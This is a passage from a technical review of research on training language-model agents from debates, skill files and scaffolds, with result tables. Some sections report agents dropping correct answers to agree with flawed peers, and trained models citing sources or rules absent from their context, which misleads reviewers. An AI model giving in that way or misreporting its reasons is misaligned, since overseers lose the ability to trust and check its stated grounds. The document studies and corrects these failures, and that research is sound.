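A student trained on debates therefore needs to be compared with a stronger baseline than the untrained model. The obvious choice is a student trained on solutions that a single agent wrote using as many tokens as the debates.

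### When agents talk each other out of the right answer

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared votes before and after two rounds of debate in ten groups of three agents. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and in seven on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. A group of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents dropped from 40% to 28% on MMLU but improved from 61.0% to 64.8% on GSM8K. Agents often abandoned correct answers after reading a peer's flawed reasoning, because they tended to agree with it rather than challenge it.

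A student trained on unfiltered debates could learn to give in too. Keeping only the traces that end correctly removes the worst examples, but if most of the remaining changes of mind are improvements, the student gets little practice at keeping a correct answer under pressure.

Whether revision helps depends on how accurate the student already is. Suppose it learns to correct 30% of its wrong answers but also spoils 10% of its right ones. A student that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66%, while one that starts at 88% falls to about 83%. Teaching a strong model to revise its answers can therefore make it worse unless it also learns when to keep them.

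### Learned self-correction or better data

AgentArk's students trained on many correct solutions, so they might have improved without learning anything from the debates. In a side experiment, Luo and colleagues made training data with agents that answered independently and voted. Trained on this data, Qwen3-8B scored just over 88% on GSM8K with plain fine-tuning and about 88.6% with data augmentation, compared with 86.7% and 87.1% on debate data. Only process-aware distillation did better with debates, by about half a point. The differences are small, but they are not evidence that the exchange between agents was essential.

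*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the needed comparison. Three copies of a small model debated for two rounds. The researchers then trained the model, without an answer key, to prefer responses that agreed with the final majority over those that didn't. On the MATH dataset, this raised the accuracy of four models, each working alone, by 7 to 17 points. The same kind of training on a vote over first-round answers added at most 4 points.

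Debate therefore produced better training data than a single vote. Another experiment tested whether the models also needed to see their peers' arguments during training. The table shows each model's accuracy (%) on GSM8K when it answers without reading other agents' work.

| Model | Untrained | Trained without peers' arguments | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 57.3 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
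| Phi 4B | 67.3 | 74.7 | 76.6 |
| Llama 8B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 77.7 |

Of the 9 to 20 points gained, only 1 to 2 came from peers' arguments, so most of the benefit came from the choice of responses. Some of the gain also came from learning to be brief, because responses were limited to 256 tokens and the untrained models often failed to finish. The paper reports that the models still improved when tested without the limit.

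In *MAD-OPD*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used debate as privileged context. Two teachers of different sizes debated each task, then scored the student's own output with the transcript in view. This raised the average score on coding and tool-use tests by 1.6 to 3.4 points over the same two teachers without a debate, across six combinations of models. On one coding test, a 4-billion-parameter student beat its untrained 14-billion-parameter teacher, 29.8% to 25.6%. The debate version also gave more weight to the more confident teacher, so the debate itself may not explain the whole gain. But in tests with different numbers of rounds, students did best when the teachers revised their answers once after reading each other's, and worse when the transcript held only two independent answers or when the teachers revised a second time.

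A controlled experiment would train copies of one student on independent solutions, solutions that one agent drafted and revised alone, or solutions revised after debate. The three datasets would need to match in their questions, the tokens used to generate them, the filter and the number of examples kept. Higher accuracy on ordinary questions wouldn't show whether debate teaches self-correction, so the test would start each student from a partly written solution, sometimes with an error planted in it. If debate does teach self-correction, the debate-trained student should fix more of the planted errors without spoiling more of the correct solutions.

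### What still needs separate agents

One model can imitate much of a debate in a single response by proposing a solution, criticising it, trying another method and choosing between them. The planner-and-solver distillation described earlier also relies on one model's ability to play two roles.

A single model trained to imitate a debate can't easily reproduce the independent errors of separate agents. When it criticises its own draft, the draft is in its context, so an initial misreading can affect the criticism too. Training can teach the model to give the majority answer more often, but Samanta and colleagues found that sampling several answers and voting still raised accuracy after training.

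In AgentArk, Gemma-7B gained 2 to 3 points on GSM8K from debates among five different models, compared with 12 to 15 points from debates among copies of Qwen3-32B. One might hope for more from the mixed debates, since different models may know different things and a student can absorb some of that knowledge from examples.

Private information is a firmer limit. If one agent can read a company's accounts and another its contracts, a student that has seen neither can't reconstruct them, however well it argues. Tran and Kiela's information argument doesn't apply here because it assumes the single agent has the full context. Training also doesn't reproduce the agents' parallel work. Five agents can read and take notes on five long documents at the same time, while a single run of one model has to write its notes one token at a time.

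## Skill files for agents

A single agent can also load a written procedure only when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) defines skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that agents can discover and load. Anthropic launched the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. A sample folder in Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* covers the company's branding and contains a main file named SKILL.md, two other documents and a Python script that applies a template. At first the agent's context includes only each skill's name and description, so a large library takes up little space until the agent opens a file.

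Researchers mostly study simpler skills, which are plain lists of advice. A file for cleaning tasks, for example, lists the steps in a fixed order: find the object, clean it at a sink, carry it to its destination and put it down. The task usually makes clear which file applies, so a student model asked to put a clean mug in a cupboard can, in principle, learn to follow these steps without being given the file.

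### ALFWorld and WebShop

Most of this research uses two text environments. The first, ALFWorld, simulates a home. The agent reads a list of the furniture in the room and types commands such as "go to desk 1" or "open fridge 1". The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away.

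WebShop, the simulated online shop, gives the agent a request that specifies features such as colour, size and price. The agent searches, clicks through product pages and buys something. The agent gets partial marks for a product that meets some of the requirements, but the purchase counts as a success only if it earns full marks.

*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He et al., 2026) found that skills help a lot even without training. Qwen3.5-4B completed 39.4% of 274 ALFWorld tasks without skills and 67.5% with them. On 500 WebShop tasks, skills raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 6.6% to 30.6%.

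### SKILL0: withdrawing skills during training

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, trained agents by reinforcement learning with skills in the context at the start and none at the end. The procedure is:

1. Sort a set of validation tasks into groups, one for each skill file.
2. Train with the active skill files in the context. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely.
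3. Every ten training steps, test the agent on each group with and without skills. A file's helpfulness is the accuracy with skills minus the accuracy without them.
4. Drop every file whose helpfulness is zero or negative, rank the rest, and keep as many as the current allowance permits.
5. In the last stage, train with no skills at all.

With N files and S stages, the allowance in stage s is N · (S − s)/(S − 1), rounded up. ALFWorld has six files and three stages, so the allowance goes from 6 to 3 to 0. Suppose the files' helpfulness scores in the second stage are 12, 8, 5, 3, 0 and −2 points. Step 4 drops the last two files for not helping, then keeps the top three of the remaining four.

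In the published pseudocode, the test with skills runs with all the active files in the context, so a file can score well because a different file helped on its tasks.

The skills became more helpful and then less helpful during training. The agent first had to learn to use them, and then needed them less as it learned to act without them.

SKILL0 also renders the skills and the agent's history as an image, which takes fewer tokens than text. The fairest baseline is AgentOCR, which trains with the same kind of image but no skills. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-VL models.

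| Test and model size | AgentOCR | SKILL0, tested without skills | SKILL0, tested with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 3B | 78.2 | 87.9 | 86.3 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 81.2 | 89.8 | – |
| WebShop, 3B | 56.3 | 66.4 | 64.1 |
| WebShop, 7B | 59.3 | 74.2 | 71.9 |

Restoring the skills didn't help, and restoring a trained-in system prompt often doesn't either. The WebShop test has only 128 tasks, so each 2.3-point drop there is a difference of three tasks.

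Lu and colleagues also report a 6.6-point gain for the 3B model on seven sets of search questions. Most of it comes from one set, Bamboogle, where accuracy rose from 24.0% to 63.7%. The average gain on the other six was 1.0 point.

The choice of schedule made a large difference on ALFWorld.

| Skill files allowed in each stage | Tested with skills (%) | Tested without skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
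| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | – | 78.9 |

An agent that had skill files throughout training came to depend on them. Without them, its success on heating tasks fell from 95.2% to 25.8%, and its overall score was lower than that of an agent that had never had them. This is good evidence for withdrawing skill files before training ends.

The five-stage schedule's result is harder to explain. Lu and colleagues give a mathematical argument that removing fewer skills at a time should keep training stable, yet this schedule also did worse than training without skills. Its final skill-free stage was shorter, but that can't explain its low score with skills. The paper gives one score per schedule, so some of these differences may come from variation between runs.

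### SKILLC: extra credit for success without the skill

SKILL0 compares performance with and without skills only to decide which files to keep. When it updates the weights, it doesn't check whether an attempt would have succeeded without the skill. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLC*, put the comparison into the update itself. For each task, the agent makes some attempts with the skill and some without it. An attempt with reward R then gets the score

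(R − m)/s + 0.4 × [(R − m′)/s′ ± C]

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation for the whole batch, and m′ and s′ are those for attempts at the same task under the same condition, with or without the skill. C grows with the skill's advantage on that task and is zero if the skill doesn't help. Training adds C for attempts without the skill and subtracts it for attempts with it.

Suppose the agent succeeds in three of four attempts with the skill and one of four without it, in a batch where half of all attempts succeed. The skill's advantage is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so at full strength C is also 0.5.

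| Attempt | Score from the batch alone | SKILLC score |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the skill | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| Success with the skill | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Failure without the skill | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Failure with the skill | −1.00 | −1.89 |

The rare success without the skill now counts for nearly twice as much as a success with it. As the agent learns, the skill's advantage shrinks and C falls to zero. The software also provides the skill on fewer of the agent's attempts and eventually stops providing it.

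With Qwen2.5-7B and no skills at test time, SKILLC averaged 90.6% on ALFWorld and 74.0% on WebShop over five runs, compared with 85.9% and 70.9% for SKILL0. Success rose from 55.5% to 88.9% on tasks with two objects but fell from 100% to 88.5% on the simplest task type. When Lin and colleagues removed the paired attempts, the ALFWorld score dropped to 87.3%.

These results are less impressive beside GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses no skills. GiGPO compares different actions taken from the same situation, which gives the agent more precise feedback on each step. It scored 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop in the same comparison, so a better training algorithm achieved about as much as SKILLC's skills did. SKILLC builds on GRPO, which scored only 77.6% and 66.1% without skills. SKILLC's skills and GiGPO's more precise feedback might work together.

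### SIRI: distilling only the useful actions

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, did combine skills with GiGPO, and had the agent write the skills itself:

1. Train the agent with GiGPO until it can complete a reasonable number of tasks.
2. Have the agent summarise its successful attempts as skills, each with a condition, a strategy and a few key steps.
3. Test the skills by running half the attempts at each task with them and half without. Keep skills that raise the average return and retire those that lower it.
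4. Train the agent to take the useful actions without the skills in its context.

Step 4 is selective. It uses an attempt only if the skills raised the average return on that task, and within the attempt it gives more weight to actions that GiGPO rated more highly. The loss is

−Σ w · log P(action token | context without the skill)

where w is zero for actions with no positive rating and for everything the agent wrote as reasoning. This step therefore can't teach the agent to write "according to the skill", a habit that causes trouble in supervised training.

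With Qwen2.5-7B, SIRI scored 93.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO alone. That is a difference of about three tasks on a validation set of 128. The gain on WebShop is larger, from 72.8% to 81.3%.

Another WebShop test measured the effect of distillation (step 4). Before distillation, the agent scored 80.5% with its skills and 71.9% without them. Afterwards, it scored 81.3% without them, so distillation recovered everything the skills had added. Early in training, skills written by Gemini 3 Flash helped more than those the agent wrote itself, but by the end the two were about equally useful. These are single runs, but a claim of internalization needs this kind of comparison with and without skills.

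### The supervised recipe and its defect

Supervised training is simpler. Developers run a model with the skill in its context, keep the successful trajectories, remove the skill text from them and fine-tune the same model on what remains. Meta used a similar method for Llama 2's safety preprompts. Liu and colleagues tried supervised training on ALFWorld, WebShop and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the agent must infer the rule that transforms one grid into another. Their agent could write and run code to test possible solutions.

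The recipe raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on ALFWorld from 39.4% to 83.9% without skills at test time. When the researchers left the skill in the training input, the model reached only 76.3%. A model trained on 773 successful trajectories produced with the skill scored 82.5%, while one trained on 773 produced without it scored 54.7%. The trajectories produced without the skill probably covered easier tasks, because the model could solve them unaided, but a gap this large suggests that the model learned something new from the skill-guided demonstrations.

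A trajectory can still mention the skill after the developer has deleted it. In one ARC trajectory, the agent found that a file was missing and wrote, "According to the task guidance, I need to create it." Training on this trajectory without the skill rewards the model for citing guidance it can't see. Liu and colleagues call this context misalignment. The term covers only references to missing sources, not wrong actions or ordinary plans. For example, "According to the provided guide, I should open the container" is misaligned if there is no guide, but "I should open the container" is acceptable.

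After the skill was deleted, between 18.3% and 75.4% of the successful training trajectories contained at least one such reference, depending on the model and environment. The trained models made such references in 12.2–46.0% of test trajectories, compared with at most 1.5% for the untrained models.

These figures include references to named strategies that only the skill contained, such as a "Destination First Policy". If only explicit claims about instructions or guidance count, the range is 2.8% to 34.8%. The largest relative drop is for the 9B model on ALFWorld, from 33.9% to 5.1%. That model had mostly learned the skill's vocabulary and less often claimed to be reading instructions.

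### The paired audit

To correct the training data, Liu and colleagues needed to find the references that deleting the skill had made false. They had another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, check each output without the skill. If it found an unsupported reference, it checked again with the skill restored. Each sentence gets the label

b = A(without skill) × [1 − A(with skill)]

where A is 1 if the sentence cites a source missing from that context and 0 otherwise. "Per the heat skill rule" gets a label of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. A reference to a manual that never existed gets 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, because deleting the skill didn't cause the error.

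The audit appears reliable. Human reviewers agreed with 255 of 260 sampled positives. GPT-6.1 Sol rechecked 1,245 test trajectories that Kimi had passed, and reviewers confirmed only five misses.

Telling the teacher not to mention the skill made the problem worse when Liu and colleagues tried it on 1,000 ALFWorld tasks. The share of trajectories with a reference that became false rose from 38.9% to 51.9%. Some outputs cited the ban itself, for example by noting that the system instructions said not to mention the skill. Those references also became false, because the ban was part of the deleted text. The rate also rose on the 465 tasks that the teacher solved under both prompts, from 31.6% to 41.7%, so a change in which tasks it solved can't explain the result.

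### Masking and rewriting false references

Auditing everything with a large model is expensive, so Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to find the sentences. One of its inputs is how much the skill raises the probability of each token:

log P(token | with skill) − log P(token | without skill)

If the word "skill" has a probability of 30% with the skill in the context and 0.1% without it, the log-probability difference is ln 300, or about 5.7. The classifier uses the average difference over the sentence and the highest average over any four consecutive tokens. The four-token average picks out a short phrase inside a long sentence.

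A sensible plan also becomes more likely when the skill is in the context, so probability alone can't separate a false reference from useful advice. The classifier therefore adds the model's internal activations for the sentence, which carry information about its meaning. On separate ARC tasks, only 2.5% of the sentences flagged by a version without the activations were false references. Simple word matching also failed, especially on WebShop, where words like "instruction" have ordinary uses.

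The team then corrected the flagged sentences in one of two ways. Masking sets the loss on those sentences to zero. They remain in the training text, so later actions keep their original context, but the model isn't trained to write them. Rewriting uses a large model to rephrase the reference so that it makes sense without the skill, then checks the result. The table gives success rates in percent, with the percentage of trajectories containing a false reference in brackets.

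| Test and model | Skill deleted, no correction | Masking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4B | 83.9 (16.1) | 85.0 (4.4) | 85.4 (1.8) |
| ALFWorld, 9B | 82.8 (33.9) | 85.8 (1.8) | 83.6 (2.6) |
| WebShop, 4B | 39.2 (46.0) | 41.6 (3.4) | 37.4 (13.2) |
| WebShop, 9B | 46.8 (12.2) | 47.0 (1.0) | 49.2 (0.8) |
| ARC, 4B | 13.3 (15.8) | 16.8 (1.3) | 9.8 (1.3) |
| ARC, 9B | 27.5 (37.3) | 29.5 (10.3) | 29.5 (6.0) |

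Masking reduced false references by 72.5–94.6%, with no statistically significant change in success. For the 4B model, masking removed the loss from at most 1.21% of the training tokens. Masking the same number of random sentences on WebShop left the false-reference rate at 49.4%, so training on less text doesn't explain the improvement. When the loss on the flagged sentences was only reduced, the rate was 28.4%.

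Masking is also cheap. For the 9B model's 2,281 ARC trajectories, a full audit with rewriting cost about $1,378 in model calls. When the classifier chose the sentences, rewriting them cost $165 and masking them cost nothing, although labelling the classifier's training data had cost $464.

Reinforcement learning after the supervised stage didn't eliminate false references. Models trained without correction kept 69–86% of their original rate, even as their task success improved. A reward for completing the task doesn't depend on whether a cited source exists.

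### How the two approaches compare

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with SKILL0 and with reinforcement learning that used no skills. These are the ALFWorld results for Qwen3.5-4B.

| Training | Success (%) | False references (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with masking | 85.0 | 4.4 | 1.25 |
| SKILL0 | 81.0 | 2.9 | 19.1 |
| GRPO, no skills | 92.0 | 0.0 | 5.65 |
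| Supervised with masking, then GRPO | 96.4 | 1.8 | 5.93 |

Supervised training beat SKILL0 in about a fifteenth of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SKILL0, because the researchers had moved it to their own training software and the supervised time leaves out collecting and correcting the data. Those steps probably don't account for the gap, because for the same model on WebShop, collecting the trajectories took 24 minutes on up to 32 GPUs and finding the false references took another 36 minutes.

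GRPO without skills did better than either method, which is a more serious challenge to both. Lu and colleagues had found the opposite, with SKILL0 scoring 9 points higher than the same training without skills. The starting models may explain the difference. Qwen3.5-4B already completed 39.4% of the tasks unaided, while the older model that Lu and colleagues used completed 17.6%. An agent that often succeeds by chance or existing ability produces plenty of successful attempts for reinforcement learning to reward, and needs a written procedure less. Skills may still provide a better starting point, since supervised training followed by GRPO scored highest and took only slightly longer than GRPO alone.

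### Why false references matter

Reviewers often check an agent's stated reasons and sources. If an agent deletes a file "per the retention policy", a reviewer will look for that policy. If it isn't in the context, the reviewer can't easily tell whether the agent invented it, remembered it from training or read it in a document missing from the log. The same problem arises with the legal model that cited precedents nobody had supplied.

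Liu and colleagues add that an agent may keep following remembered rules that conflict with its visible instructions. If a company changes its refund policy, for example, the agent might still cite and apply the old one.

Masking makes the agent's statements easier to check against its context, but they still don't fully explain why the agent acted. When a trained agent writes "according to the skills", it is partly right, because a skill did shape its behaviour during training. After masking, the agent takes the same action without mentioning where the habit came from. The reviewer no longer has to look for a source that isn't there, but can't tell that a deleted document influenced the decision.

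### SkillCore: which skills to train in

ALFWorld's skills are all general procedures, so it makes sense to train them all into the model. Real skill libraries also contain private interfaces, company data and scripts. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) trains general skills, such as debugging, code review or extracting a table, into the weights and keeps skills tied to a particular system or task available for the agent to load.

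The team argues for training skills into model weights because agents rarely use them. Of about 3.35 million real agent trajectories, only 3.2% loaded a skill successfully and then did something further. The team selected 44,960 of these, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated each trajectory's quality and each skill's reusability from 1 to 5. When the agent had actually applied a skill rated 4 or 5 in a good trajectory, software removed the skill's text, the call that loaded it, any later reading of its files and any remarks about using it. Claude rewrote passages that mixed such remarks with useful content. After further checks, 10,037 edited trajectories remained.

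Removing the remarks about the skill is meant to fix the same defect as masking. Scaffold training masks a reviewer's remarks for the same reason. However, SkillCore doesn't measure how often the trained models still cite missing skills.

The researchers mixed the edited trajectories with others that kept their skill calls, so that the model would still learn to load skills. They then ran two tests. In the first, the model continued 348 partly completed tasks from the point where the original agent had loaded a general skill, but without the skill's content, and Claude rated each continuation from 1 to 5. In the second, the model continued 228 tasks from the point where the original agent had loaded a task-specific skill, and the researchers recorded whether it tried to load one too. In the table, "unedited data" is the number of trajectories with skill calls as a percentage of the number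 without them.

| Model | Unedited data | Calls a skill on task-specific tasks (%) | Calls a skill on general tasks (%) | Change in quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 50.0 | 16.7 | – |
| | 0% | 13.2 | 2.6 | +1.23 |
| | 10% | 44.3 | 12.4 | +0.95 |
| | 25% | 52.6 | 19.5 | +1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Untrained | 65.4 | 33.6 | – |
| | 0% | 7.0 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| | 10% | 60.1 | 21.6 | +0.45 |
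| | 25% | 65.8 | 30.2 | +0.22 |

Training only on edited trajectories gave the best quality ratings but nearly stopped the models from loading skills, even those containing information the models couldn't know. Adding unedited trajectories restored skill loading. However, the default 25% mixture returned call rates to about their starting levels on both kinds of task, so it did little to teach the models to load one kind of skill and not the other. For the larger model, the 10% mixture looks like a better compromise because it kept the full gain in quality and most of the task-specific calls.

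The paper's headline improvements of 54.4% and 24.8% come from models trained only on edited trajectories, and the larger model was also trained on twice as much data. With the default mixture, quality rose by 42.8% for the smaller model and 7.3% for the larger one.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the skills. On test tasks that used skills absent from the final training data, the smaller model's answers beat the untrained model's 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% overall. Liu, Ai and colleagues interpret this as transfer between skills, but training on any 10,000 good agent trajectories might have had a similar effect. Training on equally good trajectories that had never involved a skill would help to distinguish between these explanations.

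In the closest control, the smaller model trained on the same trajectories with the skills left in, and its quality rose by only 16.4%. But that model tried to load a skill on 44.5% of the general tasks, and the test withheld the skill's content, which accounts for some of its disadvantage. The tests also replayed recorded tool results instead of running the agent's commands, so they don't show whether either model would have completed the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only judge of quality, and it had also selected and edited the training data, so its judgments may favour models trained on that data.

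The dividing line mixes whether a skill is worth training in with whether the model can do without the file. Claude's rating of how widely a skill applies indicates the first, but the second depends on what the file contains. A widely useful skill may rely on a script or a price list that changes every week, and a procedure used by only one team may be easy to learn. When a skill contains both a procedure and a script or price list, a developer would do better to train in the procedure and leave the rest in the file.

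## A complete agent scaffold

A specialised agent scaffold can combine tools, control code, skill files and a memory file of lessons from past failures. The best combination depends on the kind of work, so a general-purpose agent must make do with a shared scaffold or choose among many. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to train the effects of whole scaffolds into Qwen3.5-9B so that the model could work under a plain one. On-Policy Harness Self-Distillation, described earlier, had done this only for short workflows that take no actions in an environment.

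The plain scaffold has a brief system prompt and a single tool, which runs a shell command. The team tested it in three domains:

- SpreadsheetBench Verified, where the agent edits real spreadsheets (100 test tasks).
- AppWorld, where it operates simulated apps through their programming interfaces (56 test scenarios of three tasks each, which count only if all three succeed).
- USPTO Retrosynthesis, where it sees a molecule and a type of reaction and must name the starting molecules (100 test tasks).

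### Actions that exist under only one scaffold

The obvious approach, fine-tuning the student on trajectories from an agent running under the specialised scaffold, can teach the student actions that the plain scaffold doesn't offer. The chemistry scaffold, for example, has a tool called smiles_check that tests proposed molecules. When Ye and colleagues trained the student on GPT-5.6 Sol's trajectories under this scaffold, it kept calling tools that the plain scaffold lacks, often until it ran out of turns. Its success rate under the plain scaffold fell from 12% to 3%.

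The two scaffolds also give the agent different information. A specialised scaffold may reject an agent's attempt to finish and explain what is wrong, whereas the plain scaffold accepts the attempt. A student that has learned to rely on the explanation never receives it in the plain scaffold.

As described earlier, trained agents can fail when only the names of their tools change. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger change by merging tools in ALFWorld. The call Go(receptacle="drawer 1") became ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1"), and the software rejected the old form even though it meant the same thing. Agents trained with minimal tool descriptions did much worse after the merger.

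*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) measured the effect on coding agents. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that three fine-tuned models and their shared base model solved under each of four scaffolds.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
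| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

SWE-Lego was trained on OpenHands trajectories, and OpenCode couldn't read most of its tool calls. Thangarajah and colleagues blame fine-tuning for the uneven results, because the untrained model's scores span fewer percentage points. But the untrained model lost 72% of its OpenHands score under mini-swe-agent, a larger relative drop than any trained model had. The trained models also beat it in eight of the nine comparisons outside OpenHands, so most of them kept part of what they had learned. The exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode, which scored below the untrained model because of the incompatible call format.

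Some models work well in different scaffolds. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports good transfer across eight configurations from six scaffold families. A developer can also filter the training data. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, discarded trajectories that contained calls to undefined tools. Filtering works for stray calls, but not when the useful steps depend on special tools.

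### Turning a scaffold into guidance for a reviewer

Ye and colleagues get around the mismatch by having a second agent translate the scaffold's help into shell commands:

1. Improve a specialised scaffold. Up to ten agents at a time study the tasks the student failed and propose changes. Another agent, based on the model Kimi K3, combines the proposals, and the student tries the failed tasks again. This repeats for three rounds.
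2. Rewrite the scaffold as private guidance for a reviewing agent.
3. Run the student under the plain scaffold. Before each response takes effect, the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, either passes it or replaces it.
4. Fine-tune the student on the accepted responses, without the guidance.

In step 1, a task leaves the process once the student passes it, so the procedure doesn't check whether the student still passes it after later changes. The changes also have to address failures that several tasks share, which discourages fixes for individual training tasks. Only the chemistry scaffold ended up with separate tools, so the evidence on distilling tools comes from chemistry. The other two scaffolds consist mainly of skills, control code and written lessons.

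Step 2 changes each component as follows:

| Specialised scaffold | Reviewer's guidance |
|---|---|
| Tool that the student can call | Recipe for doing the same thing with shell commands |
| Control code that blocks or alters a step | Warning when the student proposes such a step |
| Skill file with a workflow | Instructions for spotting and supplying a missing step |
| Memory of past failures | Signs of each mistake and a suggested correction |

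Only the accepted response runs, and only that response and its result enter the student's context for the next turn.

The reviewer can't inspect the student's files or see the correct answer. It may replace at most five responses in an attempt (three or one in some runs), and it is told to make the smallest correction that works. It writes each replacement in the first person, as if the student had noticed the problem itself. This could produce the false references that Liu and colleagues found in skill training. Ye and colleagues therefore removed trajectories that named private files and masked the reasoning in the 8.2% of replacements that sounded like a reviewer's comments.

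Other methods intervene differently. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), an expert model takes over at a random turn and continues from there. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes turns from student and teacher and records the teacher's choice at every turn. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), the teacher reads the whole trajectory before correcting a mistake, and the student then continues. That teacher can see what the mistake led to, whereas the reviewer in Harness-Zero must predict whether a response will cause trouble.

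The reviewer replaced 15% of responses on AppWorld, 54% on spreadsheets and 88% in chemistry, where it wrote 94% of the tokens the student trained on.

### A spreadsheet example

Many SpreadsheetBench tasks leave a few worked examples in the range the agent must fill. The agent should infer the rule from these cells and leave them unchanged. Suppose the range is B3:B40, with examples in B3 and B4. The student works out a rule, writes its results into all 38 cells, including the two examples, saves the file and proposes to finish.

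The specialised scaffold would compare the original and saved files, find that the examples had changed and reject the finish. The plain scaffold would accept it. When Ye and colleagues collect training data, the following happens instead:

1. Software finds no comparison of the two files in the student's visible history and alerts the reviewer.
2. The reviewer replaces the finish with a shell command that creates and runs a short Python script.
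3. The script opens both files, skips blank cells and formulas, and checks whether any other cell in B3:B40 has changed.
4. It prints "FAIL changed cells" and lists B3 and B4. The student sees this message on its next turn and can restore the examples and reconsider its rule.

Fine-tuning then makes the student more likely to write such a check when it would otherwise have stopped. If the reviewer had run the comparison privately and told the student to restore B3 and B4, the student would have trained on a correction without any explanation for it in its context.

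The student can also copy flaws in the check. The shortened script that Ye and colleagues publish compares only each file's active sheet, so it would miss an example overwritten on another sheet.

### Scores and token use

The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen3.5-9B. DeepAgents and Claude Code are general-purpose scaffolds.

| Model and scaffold | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry | Average |
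|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Untrained, specialised | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Untrained, DeepAgents | 35.0 | 19.6 | 7.0 | 20.5 |
| Untrained, Claude Code | 31.0 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 15.9 |
| Distilled separately for each domain, plain | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |
| Distilled jointly on all three, plain | 47.0 | 39.3 | 21.0 | 35.8 |

Distillation nearly doubled the average under the plain scaffold, far more than chance would explain. The distilled models' 2.6-point lead over the attached scaffold is much less certain. They solved five more spreadsheet tasks and six more AppWorld scenarios, but eight fewer chemistry tasks. Each score is from a single run, and with test sets this small, chance could move the gap by four or five points. The team repeated only the spreadsheet training, and the three runs scored 43%, 44% and 49%. The safer conclusion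 is that the distilled models did about as well as the untrained model with its specialised scaffolds.

The 44.3% is also the average of three separately trained models, so a developer would still have to choose the right one for each task. The jointly trained model removes that choice. It improved on the untrained model in every domain but fell short of the attached scaffolds on average. It did worst relative to the separate models on AppWorld, which supplied only 282 of the 1,269 training trajectories, so a different mix of training data might help.

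In *Latent Harness*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the weights fixed and training a small shift to the model's activations instead. The shift replaces an instruction or a scaffold and adds no tokens at inference. It recovered the gain from the original instruction or scaffold in 8 of 10 settings. A developer could swap these shifts between tasks, but would still need a way to select the right one.

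The distilled models used far fewer tokens than the untrained model with its specialised scaffold.

| Domain | Input tokens per task, untrained with specialised scaffold | Input tokens per task, distilled with plain scaffold | Reduction in input (%) | Reduction in output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 516,000 | 222,100 | 57 | 44 |
| AppWorld | 339,800 | 249,500 | 27 | 29 |
| Chemistry | 118,100 | 15,400 | 87 | 76 |

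Prompt caching would probably make the saving in money smaller, because an agent sends much of the same text again at every step.

### Comparing sources of training data

In chemistry, Ye and colleagues compared the untrained model with six students trained from it, each on 500 trajectories from a different source. They kept failed trajectories as well as successful ones, and tested every student under the plain scaffold.

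| Source of training trajectories | Success while collecting data (%) | Student's test score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, plain scaffold | 52.0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, specialised scaffold | 62.0 | 3 |
| Student, specialised scaffold | 39.4 | 12 |
| Student, reviewed without guidance | 44.2 | 11 |
| Student, reviewed with the answer known | 98.6 | 15 |
| Student, reviewed with the guidance | 59.4 | 30 |

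The reviewer that knew the answers produced nearly perfect trajectories but taught the student little. Ye and colleagues think it took shortcuts that the student couldn't repeat on new problems. Similarly, in the mathematics results described earlier, teachers that saw the solution could weaken a student's reasoning. The guidance contains procedures, such as listing several candidate reactions and checking each one, but no task answers, so the student can apply it to a new molecule.

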